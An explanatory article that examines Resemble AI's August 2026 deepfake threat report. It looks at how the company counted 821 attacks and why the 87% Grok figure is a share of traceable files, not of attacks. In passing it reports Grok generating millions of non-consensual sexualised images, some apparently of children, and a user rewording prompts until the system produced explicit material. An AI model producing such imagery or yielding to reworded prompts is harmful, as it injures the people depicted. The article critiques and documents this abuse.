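# The August 2026 report that tied Grok to most deepfake files: what Resemble AI counted and what it shows

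## What did the August 2026 report say, and who published it?

On 12 August 2026 Resemble AI, a company that sells software for spotting deepfakes, published a report on the deepfake attacks that had made the news in the first half of the year. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person or event. The finding that drew attention was that Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's company xAI, accounted for 87% of the files that Resemble AI could both count and trace to a particular AI tool.

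That is a share of files, and only of the files whose origin the researchers could establish. It is not a share of attacks, although a headline that appeared the same day turned it into one. The article under that headline, Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*, has the main numbers:

- Resemble AI went through 1,760 news reports.
- In them it identified 821 separate attacks.
- The attacks had at least 15,736 documented victims.
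- They involved about 3.46 million synthetic images, videos and audio recordings.
- Grok accounted for 87% of the files that the researchers could count and attribute to a tool.
- 137 of the attacks, about one in six, involved non-consensual sexual imagery of adults or children.

Zohaib Ahmed, Resemble AI's co-founder and chief executive, repeated some of these figures the next day in a post about a change in the business, *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection* (Ahmed, 2026). He gave the same numbers for attacks, victims and files, and the same one-in-six figure, and added that most of the files were images and video. The count of news reports, the exact figure of 137 and the Grok percentage come from press coverage. Ahmed's post does not mention Grok, which is no sign that the 87% is wrong. But the press versions of that figure are so alike that they probably come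 from one article or press release, so they do little to confirm one another.

Ahmed called the report the "H1 2026 Deepfake Threat Report" in that post and the "2026 Midyear Deepfake Threat Report" a week later.

### Attacks, files and sexual images

The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", the technique behind most current AI, and "fake". According to *Deepfake*, an explainer from the engineering association IEEE, the word emerged around 2017, when face-swapping programs began to circulate on consumer platforms. It now also covers footage in which only the lips or expression are false, and entirely synthetic scenes of people doing things they were never recorded doing.

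An "attack", in Resemble AI's usage, is one publicly reported case in which someone misused such material, however many news stories covered it. The word suggests hacking, and most of what it covers is nothing of the kind. Ahmed (2026), in *The Deepfake Watchlist*, a weekly digest of new cases, put the label "attack" on all five of the main items for 14 to 20 August:

- An app called Kromix ran 32 advertisements on Meta's platforms for making sexual deepfakes of real people, among them a prominent American politician.
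- Scammers in Australia laid a cloned voice over real footage of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese to sell a fake investment.
- A Wisconsin congressman posted altered videos of his opponent.
- Schools in Georgia and California closed after bomb threats.
- North Korean workers swapped their faces on live video calls to get jobs at American companies.

These cases came too late for the half-year count, but they show how wide a range of incidents the label can cover. The North Korean entry concerns a group that applied to more than 1,000 companies in three months. The bomb threats barely fit the usual definition of a deepfake, since Ahmed describes no imitation of a real person. Investigators in Georgia said only that the threats were "possibly generated by AI".

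A "file" is a single image, video or audio recording. Any percentage about deepfakes depends heavily on whether it is based on files or attacks, because the number of files in an attack varies enormously. The same digest mentions a Wyoming woman who joined a lawsuit against xAI. According to Ahmed, her stepfather had used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from her childhood photographs. A case like hers would count as one attack, the same as a single doctored campaign video, but as more than 7,000 files.

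Non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII, means sexual or nude images of a real adult that someone made or shared without that person's consent. The older form is a leaked private photograph, but someone can make a deepfake from an ordinary portrait.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of children. Consent is irrelevant because a child cannot give it. Many laws also cover AI-generated images, and the Internet Watch Foundation (2026), a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, assesses realistic AI images and videos as their own class of CSAM. Resemble AI files CSAM and non-consensual intimate images (NCII) under one heading, "CSAM / NCII". It put the Kromix advertisements there, although the victims Ahmed describes are adults. The half-year report's count of 137 sexual attacks also combines adults and children.

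Nudification is the use of AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear nude or nearly nude. There is a trade in "nudify" apps made for this purpose. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and online harm, found that YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to such apps between December 2025 and March 2026, according to a summary in the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026). Grok is a general assistant with an image generator, but people found that it would also nudify photographs.

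### Grok, X and xAI

Grok is a chatbot, like ChatGPT. It answers questions and writes text, and it also makes images and video from a written description or a user's photograph. The image and video feature is called Grok Imagine. The posts accompanying the Wisconsin congressman's videos included the words "Made with Grok Imagine".

Unlike most rivals, Grok is built into a social network: X, formerly Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022. Users can call on Grok in a reply to someone else's post, and its answer appears publicly beneath it. X therefore has the photograph, the tool and the audience in one place, whereas someone using a separate nudify app has to find the app, upload a photograph and then publish the result somewhere.

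Grok became notorious early in 2026 after users began asking it to undress people in photographs or put them in sexualised scenes. Some of the pictures reportedly showed minors. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. Readers who saw the 87% figure in August had probably already heard about Grok's images, which helps explain why that figure, out of everything in the report, made the headlines.

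Musk founded xAI in 2023. xAI took over X in 2025, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in 2026. Some writers now call the combined AI business SpaceXAI, though xAI remains the more common name. Ahmed (2026) used the new name in *The Deepfake Watchlist* on 31 July when reporting the company's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on nudification. Grok matters to SpaceX's finances. Tom's Guide put SpaceX's AI revenue at $2.56 billion in its most recent quarter and, citing Business Insider, reported that Musk expected AI to bring in more than all of SpaceX's other products as soon as September.

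### Resemble AI

Ahmed and a co-founder started Resemble AI in 2019 to make synthetic voices for video games, because human actors could not record lines as fast as studios wanted them. The company built voice-cloning models, a watermark that marks audio as synthetic, and a tool for matching a recording to a known speaker. Its detection work grew out of these products, and its business is now detection. In the post of 13 August, Ahmed announced that Resemble AI no longer sells voice generation to new customers. Existing customers keep their service, and the voice models stay free to use.

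Resemble AI has large customers and outside funding. PYMNTS's *Resemble AI Raises $13 Million to Tackle ‘Deepfake Crisis’* lists government agencies, entertainment companies and large telecommunications providers among the users of an earlier detector. In November 2026, Microsoft named Resemble AI a certified partner for detecting deepfakes in Teams meetings, according to company posts collected in Releasebot's *Resemble Release Notes* (2026).

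On the day the half-year report came out, *Introducing DETECT-World* (TB, Meade and colleagues, 2026) presented a new product, a detector that looks for the traces known generators leave in a file. It also checks whether the scene makes physical sense, such as whether shadows fall the right way or the background moves in step with the foreground. The paper reports accuracy of 95.8% on images and 98.2% on video. Both results came from the company's own tests, and outside validation was still under way, though an outside benchmark had confirmed the audio result. Tom's Guide covered the report and the detector in one article, describing the problem and a product sold to address it within a few paragraphs of each other.

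Resemble AI thus has an interest in deepfakes looking common and dangerous. It also uses its statistics for marketing elsewhere. When it announced the $13 million, it put 2025 losses from deepfake fraud at $1.56 billion, a figure PYMNTS repeated. The company's own annual report for that year gives $1.28 billion in reported losses. The two amounts may cover different things, but the press release used the larger one.

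None of this shows that anyone distorted the Grok figure. Resemble AI sells no image generator that would benefit from bad publicity for Grok. The company also stated that the percentage covered only traceable files, or the press could hardly have reported that limit so uniformly. Its commercial interest is more relevant to which findings it chose to highlight, since a famous name helps get a report into the news.

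The August report belongs to a series that began in 2025. The first instalment covered the start of that year, and Security Magazine reported its main finding in *Deepfake-enabled fraud caused more than $200 million in losses* (2025). The second, Resemble AI's *Q2 2025 AI Deepfake Security Report* (2025), lists 487 verified incidents. The number rose to 2,031 in Resemble AI's *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025), which labels them "Unique Incidents". Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026), published in March 2026, gives 1,567 unique verified incidents for the whole of 2025.

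Because a year cannot contain fewer unique incidents than one of its quarters, Resemble AI must have changed its rules or cleaned up its data between reports, so the series can't be used to show a trend. The annual and half-year reports look more comparable, since both reduce a larger set of news coverage to separate cases. If the rules stayed the same between those two, 821 attacks in six months is a pace only about 5% above that of 2025. The sexual share fell slightly, from one in five incidents (311 of 1,567) to one in six. By this measure, the number of attacks hardly changed in the half-year of the Grok scandal, but the number of files stood out.

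### From the report to the headline

The headline in Tom's Guide ran "Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks", followed by "Elon Musk's Grok was linked to most of them", where "them" can only mean the attacks. The article's first sentence says instead that Grok accounts for 87% of the AI-generated files connected to the attacks, which readers will take to mean all 3.46 million. The second paragraph limits the 87% to files that the researchers could count and attribute to a tool. Resemble AI's figures support only this last claim.

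Not every retelling repeated the mistake. Two days later, the French technology site Begeek published *Grok* (2026), which covered much the same material in much the same order, including SpaceX's revenue and the new detector. Its headline called Grok an unwitting engine of the deepfake wave. The summary box at the top gave the 87% as a share of files and said Grok "dominates" the deepfakes recorded in 2026. Only the body of the article explained that the percentage had "une limite importante" (an important limit) because it covered only traceable files.

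The Riverfront Times article opens more carefully than the Tom's Guide headline, applying the 87% to files that researchers "could trace to a specific generation tool". But a few lines later it says the 3.46 million files approach everything that the entire internet produced in 2025. That cannot be right, because the same article says Grok alone generates over 10 billion images a month. The error probably came from mistaking a comparison of news audiences, which Tom's Guide reported correctly, for a comparison of the number of fakes. Resemble AI had added up the audiences of the outlets that covered the attacks, and the total for six months of 2026 nearly matched the total for all of 2025.

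Later in the piece, the Riverfront Times described Grok as responsible for "the majority of the world's documented deepfake harm". A count of traced files doesn't support that claim, because it leaves out untraced files and doesn't measure harm. Australian investment scams that used the faces of Albanese and nine other public figures cost their victims A$7.4 million, but each scam video would count as one file, however many people lost money to it.

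## How did Resemble AI find and count 821 attacks?

Resemble AI found the 821 attacks in news coverage, not by searching the internet for deepfakes. It gathered stories, merged those about the same case and sorted the resulting cases. Its fullest public description of the procedure is in a press release for its previous report, *Deepfakes Were an Enterprise Tech Problem; Now They Are Everyone's Problem* (2026). The press release describes a proprietary database of "verified" incidents, "continuously maintained and deduplicated from global media coverage", in which the company classifies each incident by attack type and target.

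Resemble AI emails its complete methodology for 2025 only to people who request the full report, and Ahmed refers readers of the weekly digest to the half-year report for the current version. An outsider can still follow most of the steps from the company's public pages, which also give enough totals to check one against another.

### From news stories to attacks

A public web page, Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database*, shows part of how the company collects cases. Anyone can propose a case there by sending a link to a published article. The company reviews each proposal before adding it, and refuses private media, sexual content and personal information. On the page, Resemble AI doesn't list the outlets or languages it follows, or say whether people or software do the searching.

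Resemble AI then merged stories about the same attack, reducing 1,760 stories to 821 attacks. That is an average of 2.1 stories per attack, the same as in 2025, when 3,253 stories became 1,567 incidents. Merging requires someone to decide where one case ends and another begins. In the August digest, Ahmed listed bomb threats against schools in Georgia and a ransom call to a school in California four days later as a single item, while allowing that they might be the work of unrelated copycats. The Australian item covered scams using ten different public figures. An editor could count either item as one attack or several, and the open pages give no rule for such cases.

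Resemble AI then gives each incident one attack type. By early December 2026 the database held about 2,600 incidents, divided as follows:

| Attack type | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Brand and reputation (fake endorsements, impersonation, defamation) | 807 |
| Political disinformation | 510 |
| Consumer fraud | 473 |
| NCII | 297 |
| CSAM | 256 |
| Corporate fraud | 215 |
| Cyber intrusion | 6 |
| Agentic safety failure (an AI system that acts on its own doing something unsafe) | 3 |

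Resemble AI gives each incident one type, which keeps the totals simple, but many incidents fit two. In the company's first quarterly report, *Q1 2025 Deepfake Incident Report*, product manager Magnus Solberg (2025) classified a pornographic deepfake of a Northern Irish politician as "Political" because someone had spread it before an election. If the company still sorts such cases this way, its reported share of sexual attacks is too low.

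Resemble AI also classifies each incident by medium. Video makes up 39% of the database, images 35%, audio 19% and text 5%, though text falls outside the usual meaning of "deepfake".

The company records the target separately from the victim. The trade site Manufacturing.net's summary of the 2025 findings, *Deepfake Threat Report*, defines the target as the person whose likeness someone used and the victim as whoever suffers the harm. In the Australian investment scam, Albanese was the target and the people who lost their savings were the victims. In a nudification case, the target and the victim are usually the same person. Public figures are the targets in nearly half of the incidents in Resemble AI's database, but the victims in only about a third.

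Resemble AI also grades each incident's impact from minimal to critical, but the page doesn't list the criteria. Nearly two-thirds of incidents are graded "low".

### How a file gets a tool's name

For the August report, Resemble AI also needed the number of files in each attack, the tool that made them and any money lost. Losses are the simplest to record because the company can take them from the coverage, but most coverage doesn't mention any. Only 201 of the 2,600 incidents in the database have a verified loss.

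How Resemble AI identified the tool used is the least documented part of its procedure, even though the Grok figure depends on it. The database page breaks incidents down by type, medium, target, victim and impact, but not by tool or number of files. The weekly digest has no heading for either.

The digests do mention some tools, and Resemble AI's source is fairly clear in those cases because nobody had to examine a file to identify the tool. The Wisconsin congressman's posts had a Grok label, and the Wyoming woman named Grok in a lawsuit. In July, Ahmed described a case in which xAI sued a user it accused of rewording prompts until its system produced explicit material.

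Resemble AI's earlier *Q2 2025 Deepfake Incident Report* (2025) named ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, as "the most frequently cited voice cloning platform", with 89 documented cases. It did not explain how the company had traced them, but "cited" suggests that here too it counted mentions.

Resemble AI could perhaps have run some of the files through its own software instead. But TB and colleagues describe three outputs for the company's new detector, DETECT-World: the probability that a file is fake, the moments in a video that look wrong, and the part of the frame where the problem lies. None of these outputs identifies the generator. Sexual images of children also present a legal obstacle, since possessing them is a crime in the United States and most other countries.

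Most likely, someone read the coverage and wrote down the tool and the number of files mentioned in it. If so, a journalist, a court filing, a research group or a visible label had already supplied the origin of each "attributed" file, and Resemble AI never saw most of the 3.46 million files in its total. The attributions could still be right, since a court filing can be better evidence than a detector's guess, but the reliability of the 87% would depend more on these outside sources than on Resemble AI's own forensic skill.

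### Why the successive counts do not fit together

Resemble AI has now published eight figures for periods since the start of 2025, counting two from the database:

| Period | Published | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Spring 2025 | 163 |
| January–March 2025, restated | July 2025 | 345 |
| April–June 2025 | July 2025 | 487 |
| July–September 2025 | October 2025 | 2,031 |
| All of 2025 | March 2026 | 1,567 |
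| January–June 2026 | August 2026 | 821 |
| January–June 2026, in the database | September 2026 | 960 |
| January–June 2026, in the database | December 2026 | 973 |

The figures for the quarter in the first row conflict. Solberg gave 163 incidents in one place and "over 170" in another. By July, Resemble AI had more than doubled the figure, to 345, and used the new number to calculate 41% growth in the next quarter. It also wrote in July that attacks were "doubling every six months".

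With the restated first quarter, the three quarterly counts add up to 2,863. That is far more than the 1,567 unique incidents for the whole year and a little less than the 3,253 stories they were drawn from. This is probably because the quarterly "incidents" were closer to news stories, and the company merged duplicates only for the annual report.

The quarterly reports contain good evidence for this. Solberg listed a Europol operation against AI-generated CSAM, with 273 suspects in 19 countries, as a major incident of March 2025. Resemble AI listed what is evidently the same operation, with the same figures, as a major incident of July. The third-quarter report also ranks celebrities by number of incidents, with 15 for Barack Obama and 10 for Marco Rubio. It describes one case for each. Obama's is a fake video of his arrest that Donald Trump shared, and Rubio's is an impostor who sent cloned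 voice messages to at least five officials. Both stories were heavily covered, so some of the incidents listed for each man are probably the same case counted again.

The early reports also included cases that are not deepfakes. Resemble AI's "major deepfake incidents" of the second quarter included lawyers who had filed citations invented by AI and a copyright suit by Disney and Universal against the image generator Midjourney. The third-quarter list includes a police department that used ChatGPT to add its logo to a photograph of seized drugs and accidentally altered the evidence. Solberg's list includes a flight attendant's discrimination suit against Delta Airlines, though the description of the case does not mention AI.

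Merging alone can't explain everything. If the quarterly figures were counts of stories, only 390 stories would be left for the last three months of 2025, after 2,031 in the three months before. Coverage of deepfakes did not fall by four-fifths that autumn. Resemble AI must have discarded much of the earlier material as well, or changed what it counted.

Most of the surge in incidents that Resemble AI reported for summer 2025 was an effect of how they were counted. In October 2025, the company called the rise from 487 to 2,031 incidents "unprecedented". But in late September 2026, the monthly figures in its *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database* left room for only about 780 incidents in the whole period before October 2025, far fewer than the 2,031 reported for that summer alone.

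The 5% rise in the pace of attacks from 2025 to 2026 comes from the annual and half-year reports, which at least have the same ratio of stories to attacks. The database shows much faster growth. It has more incidents than the report for the first half of 2026 (973 by December, against 821) but far fewer for the year before. At most about 1,100 are from before 2026, although the company had reported 1,567 for 2025 alone. The database page, which compares the last 365 days with the previous 365, showed growth of 105% in late September and 57% in December.

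The company's reported growth rate is 5%, 57% or 105%, depending on the page and when it is viewed. None of these figures, including the lowest, reliably shows how fast deepfake attacks are increasing.

The number of stories doesn't match either. The two latest reports used 3,253 and 1,760 stories, 5,013 in total. In late September, Resemble AI said its whole database contained about 4,800 stories, even though it had added cases from July, August and September by then. The company may have deleted stories, used some in both reports, or kept part of its collection off the public page.

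The mismatch changes the finding on corporate fraud. Tom's Guide passed on the conclusion that such fraud had "almost vanished from public view", with just 15 incidents in six months. Six weeks later the database had 52 for those same months, more than the 41 that the company had reported for all of 2025. The count of sexual attacks also rose, from 137 in the report to 226 in the database. Late additions could account for some of the difference, and the report may have used a narrower definition of corporate fraud, but the updated count shows that corporate fraud had not vanished from the news.

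The monthly figures also seem to depend on when the company searched for and entered incidents. The database has 98 incidents for April 2026 and 330 for May, and May and June together account for 58% of the half-year. The increase could be real, or it could be the result of a thorough search before the August report. The December page had one incident for the previous 30 days, a fall of 99%. Deepfakes were still appearing in November, so someone had stopped entering them or was behind.

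The loss figures are also inconsistent. The 2025 report lists documented losses of $74.9 million for corporate fraud and $1.34 billion for consumer fraud, which add up to $1.41 billion, but it gives the total as $1.28 billion. Rounding can't explain the gap, because the consumer figure alone is larger than the stated total. A single case accounts for $700 million of the losses, so correcting or reclassifying one entry could change the sum substantially. The stated total and the breakdown probably came from different versions of Resemble AI's database.

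Another figure suggests that the count includes old cases. In its March 2026 press release for the 2025 report, Resemble AI stated that the average corporate incident stayed in the news for 3.5 years. An incident that began in 2025 could have been in the news for at most 15 months by then, so either the figure measures something else or some "2025" incidents were years old and had returned to the news.

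### What news coverage leaves out

A count of this kind depends on what news outlets choose to cover. By Resemble AI's own figures, 81% of the unique incidents in 2025, about 1,270 cases, had coverage from only one outlet. Each would be missing from the count if that outlet had passed on the story or if Resemble AI did not follow it. No second outlet had checked the facts in these cases. Unless the company did further checks that it hasn't described, "verified" can mean little more in most cases than that a journalist reported the incident and someone at Resemble AI found the report credible. Some single-outlet cases may also be duplicates, because two local stories about the same school, with different details, are easy to mistake for two attacks.

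Fame has a large effect on the count. The news site Cybernews used the database to look at incidents involving serving American officials and found 156 over two years. Moore reports in *New report claims Trump is the most-deepfaked US politicans* that 90 of those concerned Trump, 13 Rubio and 12 Vice President JD Vance. Because every fake of a president is news, these figures don't show that scammers and hoaxers target Trump seven times as often as Rubio. Moore also points out that Trump likes to post such images of himself, and those are hardly attacks on him.

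In the first quarterly report, North America had 38% of incidents, Asia 27% and Europe 21%. Australia, Africa and South America together had the remaining 14%, and Solberg acknowledged that this low share might reflect "reporting disparities rather than actual incident rates". A search that relied mainly on English-language news would produce similar shares even if deepfakes were spread evenly around the world.

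In some cases, the people involved prefer to keep quiet. Resemble AI suggests that a company that has wired money to a fake executive has reasons not to tell its investors. According to Tom's Guide, 14 of the 15 corporate cases in the August report appeared in just one publication. Victims of sexual deepfakes have stronger reasons for silence, and when they are children, schools and courts often protect their identity. Many such cases will reach the news only after an arrest or a lawsuit.

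Newsworthiness also affects which tools get named. After January 2026, a reporter had much more reason to mention that someone had used Grok than that they had used an obscure nudify app, because Grok was already the subject of a scandal.

Academic researchers who count deepfakes from the news run into many of the same problems. The creators of the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database collected cases by hand from English-language news sites and social media, and used each case to find others, according to Fraunhofer AISEC, a German cybersecurity research institute. That method also favours stories that are in English or connected to other cases. But they worked from a codebook, a written set of rules for recording and classifying cases, so a second team can check whether it gets the same result from the same cases. Resemble AI advertises its 2025 count as "peer-reviewed", which would normally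 mean that independent experts had assessed it, but names no reviewers or journal beside the claim.

### What Resemble AI gains from the count

The reports are sales material as well as research. Resemble AI ended the third-quarter report by writing that the quarter's events "validate Resemble AI's strategic pivot toward enterprise deepfake detection" and had created "unprecedented demand" for its products. It released the 2025 report with a browser extension for spotting fakes, a detection bot for X and new features for business customers.

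TB and colleagues presented DETECT-World on the day of the August report. They argue that older products fail on content from new generators, and that new generators appear all the time. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, now has more than 2.2 million variants. TB and colleagues report that DETECT-World caught about 95% of fakes made with Haotian AI, a live face-swapping tool marketed to scammers, in internal tests, without having trained on it. Customers who have just read about 821 attacks are more likely to want such a product.

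This interest gives Resemble AI a reason to report high totals and steep growth, and the language of the early reports ("epidemic proportions", "global crisis") fits that. It gives the company a less clear reason to blame Grok. DETECT-World is sold on its ability to recognise generators it has never encountered, and finding that one very famous generator made 87% of the traceable files does little to promote that ability. The attribution to ElevenLabs in 2025 deserves more suspicion, because Resemble AI was still selling synthetic voices when it named a competitor as the tool most often behind voice fakes.

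The method also has strengths. When Resemble AI cleaned up its 2025 data, it dropped a record quarterly count of 2,031 incidents and published a total for the whole year that was lower than that one quarter's, which suggests it wasn't only seeking the largest number. It now reports the number of stories alongside the number of incidents, and it disclosed the 81% single-outlet share itself. Each case should trace back to a published article, so an outsider with access to the records could check them one by one. That is impossible with the estimates of "attempted attacks" that security companies often derive from their own customers' traffic.

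The count for the first half of 2026 has been fairly stable so far. It rose by 17% between the August report and late September, but by only about 1% from then until December. So it is reasonable to believe that the press covered between 800 and 1,000 separate cases in those six months, give or take some duplicates and a few entries that have little to do with deepfakes.

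## Was Grok behind most of the 821 attacks?

The published figures do not show that Grok was behind most of the 821 attacks, and what is known about those attacks makes it unlikely. The 87% is Grok's share of the files that Resemble AI could count and trace to a tool. Neither the press coverage nor Resemble AI's public pages say how many attacks involved Grok, so its share of attacks can't be calculated.

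### How one attack can supply most of the files

Suppose researchers find 100 attacks. In one, somebody used tool A to make 3,000 images. In each of the other 99, somebody used a different tool to make five.

| | Attacks | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 1 | 3,000 |
| Other tools | 99 | 495 |
| Tool A's share | 1% | 86% |

Both percentages are correct, but anyone who read the 86% as a share of attacks would attribute 86 attacks to tool A, when it accounted for one.

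Tool A's share of files depends heavily on the size of that one case. If the user in that case had stopped at 300 images, the share would have been 38%, and the number of attacks would have been the same.

Resemble AI's percentage also leaves out files with no known tool, which can distort the result further. If news stories name the tool in tool A's case but in only 33 of the other 99, there are 3,165 traced files and tool A's share of them is 95%, although nobody has made more images with it. The percentage can also be too low if some of the untraced files came from tool A.

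### Where the 87% may come from

The real numbers are similar to the invented ones. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days last winter. Resemble AI's total for all 821 attacks is about 3.46 million files. Three million is 87% of that total.

If the percentage comes from there, one episode accounts for nearly all of Grok's share. This is an inference, because the press coverage doesn't give the number of files traced to Grok or the total traced to any tool.

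Resemble AI knew of the estimate, because Ahmed cited it in his digest for the week of 31 July to 6 August, just before the half-year report came out. The Riverfront Times called the 11 days "the underlying event driving that number", but did not say whether this came from Resemble AI or was its own reading.

Resemble AI's total of 3.46 million files probably includes the roughly three million images in CCDH's estimate, although the matching percentages don't prove it. "About three million" could mean anything from 2.95 to 3.05 million, which would give a share between 85% and 88%, and other pairs of numbers also produce 87%. For example, Resemble AI might have traced only a million files to any tool, 870,000 of them to Grok, and left 2.46 million unattributed. But CCDH had already attributed its three million images to Grok, so Resemble AI could hardly have counted them without doing the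 same. If it left them out, the 3.46 million files must have come mostly from some other enormous case, which none of the coverage mentions.

In that case Resemble AI must have traced almost every file it counted. If three million files are 87% of those traced, then at least 3.43 million were traced, which leaves no more than about 30,000 of unknown origin. Probably a few huge cases make up most of the total, and in those cases a research group or a court had established both the number of images and where they came from. Many news stories about deepfakes don't name the tool, but those stories are also unlikely to report thousands of files.

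The average number of files per attack changes a great deal when the episode is removed:

| | Attacks | Files | Average per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Grok episode | 821 | 3.46 million | about 4,200 |
| Without it, if it counts as one attack | 820 | 0.46 million | about 560 |

Even 560 is probably far more than a typical attack involves. A scam may need only one video, and a few cases like the Wyoming woman's, in which a single abuser made thousands of images, would raise the average.

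Grok's share of the remaining 460,000 files would be small. Its total can't be more than 87.5% of 3.46 million, or 3.03 million files, because a higher share would have rounded to 88%. That is only about 30,000 more than CCDH's estimate, so Grok would account for at most 6% of the files that Resemble AI counted outside those 11 days. The limit rises to 15% if the company entered 2.95 million for the episode instead of three million, but other tools would still have made the great majority.

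Part of the three-million-image estimate also falls outside the half-year that Resemble AI's report covers, because the 11 days ran from December 2025 into January 2026, according to *Synthetic Abuse Real Consequences*, an article from the National Association of Attorneys General in the United States. If the images were spread evenly, there were about 273,000 a day. If three of the days were in December, about 820,000 images belong to 2025, and without them Grok would have 83% of the files. Resemble AI may have had a reason to include them all, since it works from news stories and nobody could have published the 11-day total before January.

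A lower estimate of Grok's output gives a similar result. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) describes a 24-hour count in early January by Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes. She found that Grok's account on X was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. At that rate, it would produce about 1.8 million images in 11 days. With that figure in place of CCDH's, Grok still accounts for 79% of the files.

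Grok's share of files is therefore high under all of these assumptions. The assumptions don't affect its share of attacks, because an episode can count as one attack whether it produced one million images or three million.

### How many of the attacks could have involved Grok?

To link Grok to most of the 821 attacks, Resemble AI would need to have connected it with at least 411. Only 137 involved sexual imagery, the kind of abuse Grok became notorious for. Even if Grok was used in all 137, it would also need to have been used in 274 of the other 684 attacks, or 40%.

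Most of those other attacks are of kinds that Grok isn't known to dominate, such as fake endorsements, political fakes and fraud. Many don't involve pictures. In Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database*, 19% of incidents are audio, and an image generator is of little use for imitating a voice in a phone scam. The database covers several years, so the mix in the first half of 2026 may have been a little different.

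If Grok had dominated the attacks as it did the files, the share of sexual attacks should have jumped. In the August report it was 17%, down from 20% in Resemble AI's report for 2025. That fall may not be real, because the database, with its later additions, puts the share for the same six months at about 24%. On either count, sexual attacks were a minority, whereas Grok's sexualised images alone would be about 87% of all the files.

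Ahmed's weekly digests offer a rough check, though he selects the most notable cases and the August issues fall after the half-year. In the week of 14 to 20 August, Ahmed labelled all five main items as attacks, and only the Wisconsin congressman's videos had a stated link to Grok. The next week Ahmed labelled three items as attacks and named Grok in none of them:

- Advertisers used the face and voice of the businessman Mark Cuban to sell fake diabetes cures to elderly people.
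- A candidate for Congress broadcast an endorsement from a Hawaiian activist who had died in 2021.
- A dating app recruited users through influencers who did not exist.

That makes one Grok case in eight attacks. The digest for 19 to 25 June, which falls within the half-year, opened with a cloned voice. Ahmed described how the widow of Phil Sayer, who recorded the "Mind the gap" announcement, had found a copy of his voice on a consumer cloning platform. A few digests can't establish a percentage, but a reader would not guess from them that one image generator was behind most of what Resemble AI tracks.

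Some sexual cases have no published link to Grok either. In the late August digest, Ahmed recalled two Texas cases from earlier in the year. Prosecutors indicted one man in January over explicit images of children he knew. Police arrested another in May, accusing him of taking photographs from schools' social media pages and using AI to make images of about 30 identified victims. Ahmed mentions "AI tools" in both cases without naming one. Either man could have used Grok, but without a published link, his case can't be counted as a Grok attack. The true number of Grok attacks could therefore be higher than any recorded number, but that doesn't show that researchers had already linked Grok to most of the attacks.

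Grok was surely behind more than one attack. The Riverfront Times lists several civil cases, including a suit in New York, a class action in California and a claim that a British member of parliament filed in June. Resemble AI may have entered some of these separately from the winter episode, but it would need hundreds more Grok entries to reach 411, a majority of the 821.

The closest thing to a published count of Grok cases comes from xAI. *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that the company said in a court filing that it had helped get at least 244 users arrested over child sexual abuse material. xAI made the filing in its lawsuit against a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make sexual images of children and of people who had not consented.

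The 244 arrests don't show that Grok was behind 30% of the 821 attacks. There were more arrests than the 137 sexual attacks in the August report, which include attacks on adults and attacks made with other tools. So at least 107 of the arrests can't be in that report as separate sexual attacks, either because they never made the news, they fell outside the six months or Resemble AI merged them. Even if every arrest had been a separate attack, 244 would still be well short of the 411 needed for a majority.

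*Deepfake report finds US & X lead global incidents* (Williams, 2026) summarised a study by the detection company identifAI, which attributed 51.2% of the spread of deepfake incidents to X, a Musk company. This figure measures where fakes circulated, so it isn't evidence that Grok made most of them. Someone can make a video with any generator and post it on X, and identifAI's data go back to January 2020, years before Grok existed.

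### How the press worded the finding

The Tom's Guide headline applied the 87% to attacks, which the figures don't support. The article's first sentence and Begeek's summary applied it to all the files connected with the attacks, which may be true. If the total includes the three million images, Grok made about 87% of everything Resemble AI counted, traced or not. In that case, leaving out the restriction to traceable files was careless but not very misleading. The headline's change from files to attacks is a far larger error, because readers could conclude that Grok was involved in more than 400 attacks when only a few are known to involve it.

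The correct version, "Grok made most of the files they could trace", has nine words, the same number as "Elon Musk's Grok was linked to most of them".

Articles that avoid the error can still confuse readers by switching between files and attacks. Below its headline, Begeek gave Grok's 87% share of files and, in the next sentence, said that one case in six involved non-consensual sexual images. Tom's Guide put the same two figures a few paragraphs apart. A reader could conclude that Grok made nearly all the deepfakes and that most of those were not sexual. But if the total includes CCDH's estimate, most of the files are sexualised images from Grok, even though most of the attacks were of other kinds.

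Tom's Guide drew one sound conclusion from the 87% figure: people can quickly turn a widely available image generator to abuse. That conclusion depends on how much material Grok produced, and a file count is suitable evidence of that.

### The case for counting files

A count of attacks can make a very large event look trivial. If Resemble AI entered the winter episode as a single attack, its three million images make up 0.1% of the list, the same share as one fake endorsement of a diabetes cure. CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children, and each of those adds to the total only in a count of files.

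This matters because each image can harm someone. The person in it may have to get it removed, explain it to an employer or worry about who has kept a copy, even if a single article covered thousands of similar images. The number of attacks listed also depends partly on how Resemble AI groups news stories. If newspapers had written about 500 of the women separately, the company might have recorded 500 attacks, even though Grok had made the same images.

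Files are also a better unit than attacks for judging a tool, because the company that runs a generator can limit what the generator makes but can't control how many news stories appear. Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour describes Grok's output directly. If xAI had blocked these requests from the start, and if the inference about the three million is right, Resemble AI would have counted about 460,000 files instead of 3.46 million. The attack count would have dropped only from 821 to perhaps 820, showing almost none of the block's benefit.

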